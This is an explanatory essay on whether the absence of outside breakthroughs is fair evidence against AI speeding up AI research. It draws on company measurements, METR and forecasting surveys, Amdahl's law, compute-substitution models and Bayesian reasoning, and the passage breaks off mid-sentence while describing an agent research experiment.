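# Are outside breakthroughs a fair test of whether AI is speeding up AI research?

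## What counts as an outside breakthrough, and what it is meant to test

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) use their own models to write code, run experiments and check results, and they report that this brings the next models sooner. AI research acceleration means that AI progress is faster than it would otherwise be because AI systems do part of the research. Critics argue that if the companies had found a way to make research much faster, people outside them should already see new inventions, cures and a more productive economy. An outside breakthrough is an important advance of this kind, beyond AI development itself. The dispute is over whether a shortage of outside breakthroughs is evidence that the acceleration is small or absent.

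Most of the evidence that AI is speeding up AI research comes from the companies that develop it. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merges eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but acknowledges that this overstates the gain in productivity. OpenAI gives a similar account of its own work in *Research acceleration* (2026). Outsiders can check little of this. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had unusually deep access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, but Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Outside breakthroughs are appealing as a test largely because anyone can inspect a theorem or a medicine.

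### Patel's question

An early form of the test was a question that the podcast interviewer Dwarkesh Patel put to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and repeated in *Questions about the Future of AI* (Dwarkesh Podcast, April 2025). Patel wrote that language models have memorised nearly every recorded fact, yet they "haven't, as far as I know, made a single new discovery". He thought a moderately intelligent person who knew so much would keep noticing connections. The economics blog Marginal Revolution reprinted an earlier wording in *Dwarkesh's Question* (2025), with a medical example in which someone who knows that two different things cause the same symptom might see a cure in the overlap.

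Patel received several answers. The essayist Scott Alexander replied that people miss obvious connections too. Nobody sees that "vacation" comes from vacating the city until both words are in mind at once, and there are so many possible pairings that a model has to work through them as slowly as everyone else. Another correspondent, Eric Schmidt (not the former Google executive), doubted that widely read people had left any easy connections unfound. Neither persuaded Patel. He answered that people with far less knowledge had found links of this sort, and that the number of potential connections grows with the square of the number of facts, so humanity could hardly have used them up. A million facts make about 500 billion pairs, too many for any community of readers to have exhausted, which supports Patel against Schmidt. The figure also supports Alexander, because a model cannot work through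 that many pairs either, and nearly all of them lead nowhere.

AI has since helped settle three problems from mathematicians' standing lists of open questions, all in 2026, by the count in METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?*. One was the Jacobian conjecture in algebra, which a counterexample showed to be false in three or more dimensions.

One clear case is enough to answer Patel's question of whether models could discover anything at all, but the companies' claim is about speed, which no single case can establish. Later versions of the test therefore look at rates. For *Where is the acceleration of science?*, Brand (2026) collected papers and abstracts from arXiv, the server where researchers post work before journals publish it. The number of papers per year had grown fastest in the server's AI category. Elsewhere the signs of faster science were faint. Papers did not contain more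 results, as measured by figures, tables and formal statements such as theorems, and errors in mathematical theorems had not become rarer since 2022. Brand tentatively concluded that the biggest effect of language models on open academic science might be more research about language models. Brand's averages would barely move if AI produced a handful of major results among many thousands of ordinary papers, and the paper was written in June 2026, before some of the year's largest results in mathematics. But the averages are still a fair check on any claim that AI has already made the typical scientist much more productive.

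### The four steps

For a missing cure or a flat productivity figure to count against AI research acceleration, a chain of four steps has to hold.

1. Research work gets faster. Staff at AI companies, with AI systems helping, write code and finish experiments in less time.
2. Models improve faster. The extra work shortens the time it takes to get from one level of ability to the next.
3. Better models yield discoveries in other fields, such as mathematics, medicine or materials science.
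4. Discoveries become products and measured output. Firms make and sell something new, or produce more with the same hours, and statisticians record it.

Each step can weaken the effect of the one before it. OpenAI's researchers write code faster and run more experiments, but OpenAI expects the overall pace of progress to lag behind those measures because research has many other bottlenecks.

Experts brought together in July 2025 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy institute at Georgetown University, disagreed about whether better AI research would lead to discoveries in other fields. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, report that some participants found it self-evident that an AI system able to do AI research would succeed at much else. Others thought such a system would fall far short in new fields unless someone paid to gather data and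 adapt it. The answer depends largely on two factors. The first is sample efficiency, meaning how little data a system needs to learn a new task. AI companies have ample records of how AI research is done but far fewer of how a hospital or a chemical plant runs, so a system that needs a lot of data could do well at AI research and poorly in those settings. The second is the need for serial experimentation. In many fields even the best people cannot find an answer by reasoning alone and have to use the result of each trial to design the next. Simulation or automated laboratories may speed up this process in some fields, though Toner and colleagues consider it unclear how many. They write that if systems need a lot of data or many rounds of trial and error, large effects outside AI companies will lag behind highly automated work inside them. Anthropic expects the skills to transfer to the rest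 of science.

But even Anthropic does not expect the last step to keep up. The company writes that more intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use, and that the pace of change most people feel "will still be set by the bottlenecks".

If the result at the end of this chain is missing, some step has failed or has not happened yet, but the absence does not show which one. AI research could be running at double speed while new medicines wait on trials. A breakthrough is evidence of what a model can do, but only indirect evidence of how quickly its makers developed it, since a model that human researchers built at an ordinary pace might still prove a famous theorem.

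### Discoveries, products and productivity

People who ask for outside breakthroughs often mean different things. Some want a discovery, such as a new proof or a previously unnoticed security flaw in a widely used program. Others want a working product, such as an approved drug or a new material in factory production. Economists usually look for measured productivity gains, for example a lasting rise in a country's output per hour of work.

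Whether a breakthrough is "outside" depends on which field it advances, not on who made it. *How much has discovery accelerated?* defines a discovery as any advance in public knowledge, including a more efficient version of an existing algorithm. Its data include public contests to train a small AI model in the least time. A record in one of these contests is not an outside breakthrough, because the contests measure progress in AI itself. A new theorem counts as an outside breakthrough even if an AI company's own staff prompted the model that proved it.

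The three should arrive at different times because different things have to happen first. A proof is complete once someone has checked it, and it needs no factory, customers or permit. A security flaw is nearly as quick to confirm, but making the program safer takes longer because its maintainers have to write a repair and users have to install it. Anthropic reports that in its project to find flaws in important software, its Mythos Preview model found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities within weeks, and the bottleneck moved from finding them to patching them.

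In medicine the gap is wider. An AI model might propose a promising molecule in an afternoon, but chemists still have to make it, and doctors have to give it to patients and wait to see whether it helps or harms them. The delay begins in the laboratory. Hall writes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that a report by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that researchers use AI heavily but that it helps them less with lab work. If the drug succeeds, it affects national output later still, as patients take fewer days off work or hospitals treat more people with the same staff. One advance may therefore be a discovery in one year, become a product many years later, and raise productivity only when a great many people have used it. It may also fail to get past any of these stages. Most candidate drugs fail in trials, and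 many good theorems never make money.

### How a technology reaches the productivity figures

Economists call a technology "general purpose" if it is used across the economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. Electricity is a standard example. It lit houses, drove factory machines and made the refrigerator and the radio possible. Many economists expect AI to be a general purpose technology too. If they're right, its main effects will come through what other people build with it.

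Such a technology usually needs complementary investment in new processes, skills, equipment and organisation before it brings much benefit. A hospital that buys software to read X-rays gains little if the images sit in an incompatible records system and no doctor has authority to act on the software's findings. In the Dwarkesh Podcast list, Patel made the same point with a steam engine set down in a hamlet in 1500. He wrote that the villagers would do nothing with it because they would lack the technologies that make an engine useful, and that today's world has few places ready-made for a language model.

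Diffusion is the spread of a technology through firms and households, in both the number of users and the depth of use. Both have a large effect on national output. Suppose an AI tool lets workers produce 10% more per hour on any task they use it for, and firms with a tenth of a country's working hours adopt it. If their staff use the tool for everything, national output per hour rises by about 1%. If they use it for a tenth of their tasks, the rise is about 0.1%, which would be hard to tell from noise. A survey that recorded only whether firms used AI would give the same result in both cases.

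Labour productivity is output per hour worked. A bakery that makes 1,000 loaves in 100 hours has a labour productivity of ten loaves an hour, and a bigger oven may raise that to twelve without any change in the bakers' skill or the recipe. To separate better methods from more equipment, economists calculate growth in total factor productivity, which is the part of output growth that measured growth in labour and capital does not explain. Suppose a country's output grows by 3% in a year, its hours of work by 1% and its capital (machines, buildings, software) by 4%. If a third of national income goes to the owners of capital and two thirds to workers, economists attribute about 1.3 points of growth to capital (a third of 4%) and about 0.7 to labour (two thirds of 1%). The remaining point is growth in total factor productivity. Labour productivity rose by about 2%, and about half of that came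 from having more capital per hour worked.

The distinction matters for AI because heavy spending on data centres adds to a country's capital, which can raise labour productivity even if nobody has learned to do anything better. A sceptic who wants evidence of better methods, and not only more machines, should look at total factor productivity. Neither measure would reflect a new theorem in the year it was proved.

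### Two readings of the gap

People who regard delay as normal can accept every disappointing statistic so far, because they think the acceleration is real but recent and its effects have yet to pass through laboratories, regulators and slow-moving firms. Toner and colleagues go further, describing a possible future in which AI research speeds up enormously in secret inside the companies, with few visible effects until the resulting systems are in use. In that case, a test based on outside breakthroughs would give no warning.

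Sceptics answer that delay has become an excuse for an effect that does not exist. Despite his steam engine example, Patel titled a section of a December 2025 Dwarkesh Podcast post "Economic diffusion lag is cope for missing capabilities". The objection is strongest in fields with few of the usual causes of delay, such as theoretical physics, where no regulator has to approve a paper and no factory has to retool for it. So when Brand finds no increase in results per paper across open science, slow adoption by industry cannot be the explanation. Scientists themselves may still have been slow to adopt the tools, or may use them badly, but anyone who relies on that explanation should be able to say roughly when it will stop applying.

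Much also depends on how large an acceleration is in question. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads METR's assessment as showing that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, accepts that AI is helping to improve itself but doubts that the process will run away. He estimates that a runaway would require the feedback from better AI to faster AI research to be five to ten times stronger than it is. Cotra and Naam could both be right about the present. A doubling in the pace of progress that began recently might have little visible effect on medicine or national output, whereas a runaway would be much harder to miss once its products left the companies.

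New evidence has not brought the two camps into agreement, and Toner and colleagues doubt that it easily can. Each camp holds assumptions that let it treat contrary findings as temporary. When models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, the camp that expected slow progress saw a sign of limited general intelligence, while the camp that expected fast progress blamed clumsy software that someone would soon fix. When AI took over more research tasks, the fast-progress camp saw the start of a compounding process, while the slow-progress camp replied that these were the easy tasks, which people can specify and check.

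## How much the absence of a result can tell us

A missing result counts against a claim only if the result would probably have appeared by now had the claim been true. If a friend promises to phone after landing, you learn nothing from not hearing from them during the flight, but if they still haven't called five hours after the scheduled arrival, you have a reason to check the airline's website. Both sides of the dispute over whether AI is speeding up AI research can accept this, but they disagree about when the results should have appeared.

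Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence comes in, makes the point exact. It is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 50% gives odds of 1, and 80% gives odds of 4. The rule is:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how probable an observation is if a claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. Let A be the claim that AI research acceleration is happening, and N the observation that no outside breakthrough of some chosen kind has appeared. Then:

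likelihood ratio = P(N | A) / P(N | not A)

Here P(N | A) means the probability of N if A is true. If the absence of a breakthrough is just as likely with acceleration as without it, the ratio is 1 and the absence gives us no reason to change our estimate of whether research is accelerating. The ratio is close to zero when acceleration would almost certainly have produced a breakthrough by now but an ordinary pace of research might well not have.

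If a breakthrough would make acceleration more probable, its absence must make acceleration at least slightly less probable. The popular slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence", taken literally, therefore conflicts with Bayes' rule. For this reason, the philosopher Elliott Sober read it as a claim that absence is usually not very much evidence. Strevens (2008), in *Objective Evidence and Absence*, suggested instead that absence is usually not objective evidence, since the likelihoods may have no objective values. His reading fits the AI dispute well, because there is no agreed figure for how probable a new cure would be by now if AI research were running at double speed. Two careful people can therefore draw different conclusions from the lack of one.

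### A worked example

Suppose that major discoveries in a field arrive at random, at an average rate of r a year. The probability of seeing none in T years is then e^(-rT). If r is 0.5, or one discovery every two years on average, the probability of three years without one is e^(-1.5), or about 22%. A gap of that length would be unremarkable even if the rate of discovery had not changed. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real field.

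Now suppose that AI research acceleration begins, and that after a delay of L years it multiplies the rate of discovery by m. If T counts the years since the acceleration began, the field has L years at the old rate r and then T-L years at the new rate mr. The probability of seeing nothing in all that time is exp(-rL) × exp(-mr(T-L)). Dividing this by exp(-rT), the probability of seeing nothing without acceleration, gives:

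likelihood ratio = exp(-r(m-1)(T-L)) if T is greater than L, and 1 otherwise

Acceleration adds r(m-1) discoveries a year and has had T-L years to add them, so r(m-1)(T-L) extra discoveries should have appeared by now. If that number is zero, the absence of a result is no evidence either way. If it is three, the likelihood ratio is exp(-3), or about 0.05.

Suppose breakthroughs normally arrive at a rate of r = 0.5 a year, acceleration multiplies that rate by m = 3, and we start from even odds that acceleration is happening. With no delay, the probability of seeing no breakthroughs in T = 3 years is about 1% under acceleration and 22% without it. The ratio is 0.05, which lowers the probability of acceleration from 50% to about 5%. With a two-year delay, acceleration could have raised the rate only in the third year, so the ratio is exp(-1), or 0.37, and the probability falls to about 27%.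 With a five-year delay, it stays at 50%.

In practice, nobody knows the delay. Suppose an observer gives a 20% chance to no delay, 30% to two years and 50% to five. The overall likelihood ratio is the average of the ratios for the three delays, weighted by those chances, which is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.37 + 0.5 × 1, or about 0.62. The probability of acceleration then falls to about 38%.

Some of the speed-up may also never reach other fields. If only a quarter of it does, the rate of discovery rises by 50% instead of 200%, so m is 1.5. With no delay, the ratio is exp(-0.75), or 0.47, and the probability of acceleration falls to about 32%.

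Three years without a discovery are therefore only weak evidence against acceleration if the delay is long or most of the speed-up stays inside AI research. The probabilities of acceleration in these two cases diverge as more years pass. The table gives the probability, starting from 50%, if the field still has no discovery after three, five and eight years.

| Assumption | 3 years | 5 years | 8 years |
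|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed-up, no delay | 5% | under 1% | under 1% |
| Full speed-up, two-year delay | 27% | 5% | under 1% |
| Full speed-up, five-year delay | 50% | 50% | 5% |
| Full speed-up, delay uncertain | 38% | 34% | 3% |
| A quarter of the speed-up, no delay | 32% | 22% | 12% |

With a five-year delay, the absence of outside breakthroughs tells us nothing until the fifth year, but each later year counts in full, and by the eighth the absence is strong evidence against a speed-up. If only part of the speed-up gets through, the absence is evidence from the first day, but each year without a breakthrough counts only a quarter as much, and the probability takes 12 years to fall to 5%. In both cases, the evidence grows with every such year once any delay is over, so a sceptic's argument that was premature in 2026 could be right in 2031.

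The rate r also matters, and sceptics can weaken their own test by asking for a very rare discovery. If they ask for one of a size that comes along once in 20 years, r is 0.05. With a threefold speed-up and no delay, three years without such a discovery would lower the probability of acceleration only from 50% to 43%. Smaller, more frequent discoveries make a better test. The starting date matters too. Suppose r is 0.5 again, with a threefold speed-up and no delay, but the acceleration began only half a year ago. Finding no discovery in that time lowers the probability only from 50% to 38%.

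In this example, a single success is also weak evidence of acceleration. With a threefold speed-up and no delay, the chance of at least one discovery in three years is 99%, compared with 78% without acceleration. Seeing at least one therefore raises the probability of acceleration only from 50% to 56%, and by less if the field suits AI unusually well.

In real fields, the rate of breakthroughs would rise gradually, and it would rise somewhat even without AI research acceleration, because models developed at an ordinary pace also help scientists. The multiplier m compares the rates with and without that acceleration. AI improves in both cases, so m may be well below the increase relative to the years before AI.

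### When an appeal to delay stops predicting anything

Sceptics' most general complaint about the appeal to delay is that no result could refute it. A defender of acceleration might say in the first year that discoveries will take three years, in the third year that they will take five, and in the fifth that they will take seven. In the formula, L always exceeds T, so the likelihood ratio is always 1. The defender never has to become less confident, but only because the claim no longer implies anything about what outsiders should see.

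If faster AI research cannot speed up discoveries in a field for five years, then a discovery in the first three years is equally likely whether or not AI research has sped up. A company that says it is too early to draw conclusions from a lack of discoveries in a field therefore cannot present an early discovery there as a sign of faster AI research. It can consistently expect quick results in mathematics and slow ones in medicine, as long as it says so for each field separately. Likewise, sceptics who would dismiss a new theorem as irrelevant to the pace of AI research cannot treat a shortage of theorems as evidence about that pace.

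Eliezer Yudkowsky, in an essay on the website Read the Sequences, describes someone who went further and treated a lack of evidence as confirmation. In February 1942 Earl Warren, later Chief Justice of the United States, testified at a congressional hearing in San Francisco about the danger of sabotage by Japanese Americans. When a questioner pointed out that there had been no sabotage, Warren called this "the most ominous sign in our whole situation" and took it to mean that the saboteurs were waiting to act. But if the absence of sabotage made a plot more likely, an act of sabotage would have had to make a plot less likely, and Warren can hardly have believed that.

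Treating the lack of visible results as a sign that something large was happening in secret would repeat Warren's error. The secret speed-up that Toner and colleagues describe avoids this error because it implies only that a speed-up could happen without visible results.

The complaint also applies to sceptics who expect AI research to hit a bottleneck that AI cannot remove. If they push the expected plateau back a year each time progress continues, they are doing what the defender does with L.

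It can be reasonable to change one's estimate of the delay. In the example with an uncertain delay, three years without a result should shift a believer towards the longest delay, because a shorter one would probably have produced a result by then. If acceleration is real, the probability of a five-year delay rises from 50% to 81%. But the believer must also lower the overall probability of acceleration from 50% to 38%. And since the longest delay on the original list was five years, eight years without a result would nearly rule out the claim. A defender who keeps adding two years to the delay avoids both consequences. To distinguish this from reasonable revision, critics need to know which delays the defender thought possible, and how likely each one was, before the wait began.

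The length of drug trials and the history of earlier technologies can also provide evidence about the delay. Toner and colleagues propose some more direct measurements. Researchers could check whether AI systems need less data to learn new tasks as AI research becomes more automated, how much training in simulation helps in the real world, and how well automated data collection works. Good results on all three would give a defender less reason to expect a long delay.

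### Expectations stated in advance

In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot survey to get people to commit to predictions beforehand. It asked participants what they expected to happen, and then what they would expect if AI systems achieved certain results in tests of research ability. The participants were eight experts, who had either done technical work in AI or forecast its progress, and ten "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record in forecasting competitions.

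The main question was about a threefold acceleration of AI progress. METR measured progress by effective compute, which combines growth in the computation developers use with improvements in their algorithms. If a new model uses twice as much computation as an old one, and its algorithms need half as much for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. Participants estimated the probability that, at some point before 2029, effective compute would grow by as large a factor in two years as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. The experts' median answer was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%.

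METR then asked them to suppose that AI systems did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The medians became 20.5% and 18%. The change implies a likelihood ratio of about 2.5 for the superforecasters and barely above 1 for the experts. Both groups agreed that a better-than-human score on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that each take about a day, would tell them little, since many of them already expected such a score by 2027. If a panel of experts concluded that AI could replace human researchers, the experts in the survey thought a threefold acceleration would be more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained much more doubtful.

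The experts and superforecasters disagreed most about effects outside AI. METR asked about four extreme events, including a doubling of world energy use within a year and a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. The experts' median probability was above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. When METR asked both groups to assume a threefold or even tenfold acceleration in AI progress, the probabilities rose but the gap remained. The experts generally thought a threefold acceleration implied artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI with the full range of human abilities) and expected energy use to change enormously. The superforecasters were split on what it implied, and expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent such upheavals. If none of these events happens in the years to 2029, the experts will have some reason to doubt that AI progress tripled in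 speed, but the superforecasters will have almost none.

The pilot had 18 participants, so it can only suggest where people disagree. The experts were not a representative sample, and answers to several questions differed by factors of a thousand or more, so the medians are fragile. METR also saw signs that some participants had understood the definitions differently. But before anyone knew the result, the pilot recorded how each group would interpret it, which makes later excuses easier to spot.

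Recorded expectations that name a number and a date can be proved wrong quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* describes a panel survey from November and December 2025 that asked how well AI would do on a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted that the best score would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% within weeks of the survey closing, which showed that the experts had been too cautious. The test was small (a reader commented that 33% meant five problems out of 15), and it measured AI's abilities, not discoveries in other fields.

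Economic growth is a much slower test. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), asked economists and others to forecast the American economy, both overall and under a scenario of rapid AI progress. In that scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030, and automated researchers finish years of work in months or days. In a summary of the same title, the Forecasting Research Institute says that 69 economists took part and calls the forecasts "precise, falsifiable predictions".

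The economists' median forecast for annual growth in 2025–2029 was 2.5% overall and 3.3% under rapid AI progress. But under rapid progress they saw a one-in-ten chance of growth below 1.2% and the same chance of growth above 5.5%, so ordinary growth would not surprise them even if AI had overtaken people at most tasks. They gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance. By a rough calculation that treats their pooled forecasts as bell curves, growth of 2.5% should lower that chance only to about 8%. Total factor productivity might separate the two cases better, since the economists expected it to grow by 1.2% a year overall and 2.0% under rapid progress, but the survey did not collect a range for it.

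The scenario describes how capable AI becomes, whether or not AI did the research behind it, so the economists' answers apply only indirectly to whether AI is speeding up AI research. They do point to the same disagreement as the pilot. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about the long-run economy mainly because they had different views of what very capable AI would do to it, and less because they disagreed about how fast AI would improve.

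The economist Erik Brynjolfsson warned that the gains from AI would take time to appear and that productivity might dip first. He also bet his colleague Robert Gordon that output per hour in private American businesses outside farming would grow by more than 1.8% a year on average from the start of 2020 to the end of 2029, compared with 1.1% in the 2010s. If growth falls short, he loses, even if he still thinks the gains are delayed. Fourteen forecasters answering Metaculus' *Will Private Nonfarm business productivity growth average over 1.8 percent per year* gave him a 66% chance of winning.

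If Brynjolfsson won his bet, that would be weaker evidence that AI is speeding up AI research than it might seem. In *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, McAfee (2026) reports economist Daniel Rock's view that the AI now affecting productivity is probably the machine learning of the 2010s and that generative AI is still too new to show up in national figures. If Rock is right, Brynjolfsson could win because of technology that companies developed before AI did much of their research.

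## Why faster research work need not mean equally fast progress in AI

AI companies can count the code their staff write and the hours their AI systems run, and both have grown several-fold. The pace of AI progress has probably risen by much less, because people still do part of the work and researchers often have to wait for computer chips before they can test an idea.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic measured

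By mid-August 2026, AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer) at OpenAI were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day worked by people in its research organisation. Before June, the agents had run for less time in total than people worked. The median researcher used more than $600 of computation a day through agents, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest tenth of users each used more than $7,000. People who ran experiments were running more of them, on average, than at any time since OpenAI started counting in January 2025.

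An agent-workday measures how long the software ran, regardless of the result. An agent that spends eight hours on a dead end adds as much to the total as one that spends them repairing a failing experiment, and one person can run several agents at once. Over six months, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up very little of the agents' output. OpenAI warns that measures such as the amount of code are easy to gather but hard to connect with research progress. The company's supply of chips also grew, which would have allowed more experiments even without agents.

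Code merged per engineer at Anthropic has risen eightfold since 2024, but this overstates the gain in productivity because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. In March 2026 the company polled 130 employees from its research teams, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with its Mythos Preview model as without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expects that the true gain was somewhat smaller, partly because METR has found that software developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

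Anthropic also gives each new model the same test, which is to make code that trains a small AI system run as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster on average, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. The comparison between models is informative, but Anthropic cautions that the speedup depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that nobody should expect the same gain in real training. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give an example of limited room for improvement: if the low-level code that runs on the chips is already 50% efficient, its efficiency can at most double.

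Some of the extra output is work that nobody would otherwise have done, so it need not bring the next model much closer. Anthropic gives an example from April 2026, when Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge thought the job would have taken a person four years. Published examples are also hard to generalise from because, as METR noted in July 2026, they lean towards successes.

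### The work that stays slow

Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI makes the tasks that fill 80 of those days run ten times faster. The 80 days shrink to eight, the other 20 stay as they were, and the project takes 28 days. It runs about 3.6 times faster, not ten. In general, if AI speeds up a share p of the original work by a factor s, then:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI speeds up 80% of the work in a 100-day project, the other 20 days of work remain even if AI finishes its own tasks instantly, so the whole project can go at most five times faster. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

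Those 20 days now take up 71% of the project. Making the AI tasks run a hundred times faster instead of ten would raise the overall speed-up only from 3.6 to 4.8. Extending AI's help from 80% to 95% of the work, still at ten times the speed, would raise it to 6.9. Once AI is fast, the share of the work it can do matters more than further gains in its speed.

The formula also provides a check on the companies' numbers. For a person's whole job to go four times faster, as a literal reading of Anthropic's poll suggests, AI has to help with at least 75% of it, even if AI does that part instantly. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) includes a newer Anthropic figure. Between March and August 2026, the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% to 26%. If AI did that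 26% instantly and helped with nothing else, the work as a whole would go only about 1.35 times faster. The real gain is larger because AI also speeds up much of the closely supervised work, but the calculation shows how much still depends on people.

Anthropic has already run into the problem. Its engineers, with Claude's help, produced so much code that human review became a bottleneck, and its staff had more ideas than the company could pursue.

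Amdahl's law assumes a fixed list of tasks, but a research team can change its list. If code takes almost no effort to write, the team can try ten designs instead of debating one, and the law understates the gain. The law can also overstate the gain, because people have the new tasks of checking the agents' work and correcting their mistakes.

### Waiting for chips

Even a team with no human bottleneck has to train models to find out whether its ideas work. Faster coding doesn't give the team more chips, and the largest training runs can take three months or more.

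An episode at OpenAI suggests that chips are scarce. In August 2026 the company restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons, and within a week Astra's share of the chips used for one type of training fell sharply. Other models' use of chips rose enough to offset about 85% of the drop, so OpenAI's researchers evidently had other experiments ready to run.

To see what scarce chips do to the speed-up, suppose that research progress depends equally on labour (from people and AI together) and on compute, the computing power available for experiments. If both are measured relative to their starting level, a simple version is:

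research progress = √(labour × compute)

If AI makes labour 3.6 times as productive, compute stays fixed and the two have equal weight, progress is √3.6, or about 1.9, times as fast. But compute may deserve more weight. Ho and Whitfill, writing for the research group Epoch AI, put its weight at about two thirds, based on their guess at how AI companies divide research money between chips and staff. With that weight, progress would be about 1.5 times as fast.

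The total stock of AI chips is actually growing about 3.3-fold a year, according to an estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues. But most of that growth would happen even if AI did no research, so holding compute fixed isolates what AI's research work adds. Better algorithms are also only one source of better models, because companies train each generation with more compute as well. If algorithms and compute normally contribute half of the progress each, doubling the pace of algorithmic research makes models improve only 1.5 times as fast.

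These differences matter to anyone who uses outside breakthroughs as a test. In the earlier example of a field that normally makes one discovery every two years, with no delay, three years without a discovery would all but rule out an eightfold speed-up. But if a 1.9-fold speed-up and no speed-up had started out equally likely, the 1.9-fold speed-up would still have a probability of about 21%. A sceptic who expects eight times as many discoveries because engineers merge eight times as much code is testing a claim that Anthropic does not make. Anthropic's article makes this mistake easy, though, because it puts an eightfold figure near the top and the warning about it much further down.

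### Can better ideas replace experiments?

Using the square root assumes that labour can make up for missing compute to a moderate degree. It may make up for more, since a good researcher might learn as much from one small, well-chosen experiment as a careless one learns from ten large ones. It may also make up for less, in which case untested ideas would accumulate.

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ. It is the percentage by which a company changes its ratio of compute to labour when their relative price changes by 1%. A high σ means that one can easily replace the other. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard formula that allows for any value of σ. With equal weights, and with L for labour and K for compute, it becomes:

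research effort = (½ L^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ K^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

When σ is 1, the formula reduces to the square root. When σ is 0.5, it becomes 2/(1/L + 1/K). If K is fixed at 1, this stays below 2 however large L grows. The table shows how much research effort rises if compute stays fixed.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Labour rises 3.6 times | Labour rises 100 times |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no substitution) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
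| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 1 (the square root) | 1.9 | 10 |
| 2.58 | 2.1 | 35 |

Depending on the value of σ, today's gains in labour could speed up research about twofold or not at all. If AI systems come to do the work of a hundred times the present staff, the speedup could be 35-fold or still zero, again depending on σ.

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from the choices of four companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) between 2014 and 2024. Chips became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the companies shifted heavily towards chips. On a simple reading, this gives a σ of 2.58, meaning that chips and researchers easily replace each other. Whitfill and Wu then replaced chips in the model with the number of experiments that could be run near the size of the largest current models. Those models grew so fast that each such experiment became more expensive relative to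 wages, yet the companies still spent a growing share of their money on chips. With this change, the estimate of σ was indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra labour adds nothing to research progress without extra experiments.

The data are insufficient to choose between the two versions. There are only 27 observations, one per company per year, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute. They assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive, and Chan and colleagues describe the evidence on compute as mixed. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, a model of AI research from October 2026, omits the possibility that a shortage of experiments holds back progress, leaving it for future work.

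How much faster research work speeds up AI progress depends largely on whether small experiments predict what will work in large models. If they do, a company can test many ideas with little compute, and capable staff or AI agents can make a lot of progress with the chips they already have. Ho and Whitfill propose two ways to measure this. One is to give researchers randomly chosen amounts of compute and compare how many improvements they find. The other is to check whether algorithms developed in small training runs still help in large ones, though only a few organisations have enough chips to do this in full.

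### What agents still do badly

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that AI has transformed his colleagues' work, but expects progress to be "more linear than exponential". In *Lossy self-improvement*, on his blog Interconnects, he gives three reasons.

One reason is that agents are best at improving a single score, while the best researchers balance many aims and make many ideas work together. Lambert estimates that over 90% of the challenge in the last stage of training is gaining the final 1–3% of performance, especially without making the model worse at other things. He also recalls that AutoML, software that automatically searched for better model designs, caused excitement during his doctorate but never changed his job.

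Lambert also expects each additional agent to add less than the one before. Copies of similar models tend to propose similar solutions, and people have to direct them. A researcher may gain a lot from three or four agents, but few people could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks a day. Managers will also still argue over which projects get the chips, however good the agents become, though Lambert considers this a smaller obstacle.

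Much of Lambert's case rests on his experience of building models. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested a similar idea with an experiment they call a shadow evaluation. They used two papers that were under submission to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and not yet public. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control them, and the other was about detecting when tables of new data differ from the data a model was built to handle. For each paper, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 received the main research question, six days, $3,000 of model use and computing time for experiments. It had to write a paper good enough for a top conference without being able to look up the answer. Each paper's original authors, who had spent months on the same question, then graded the agent's paper on a six-point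 scale.

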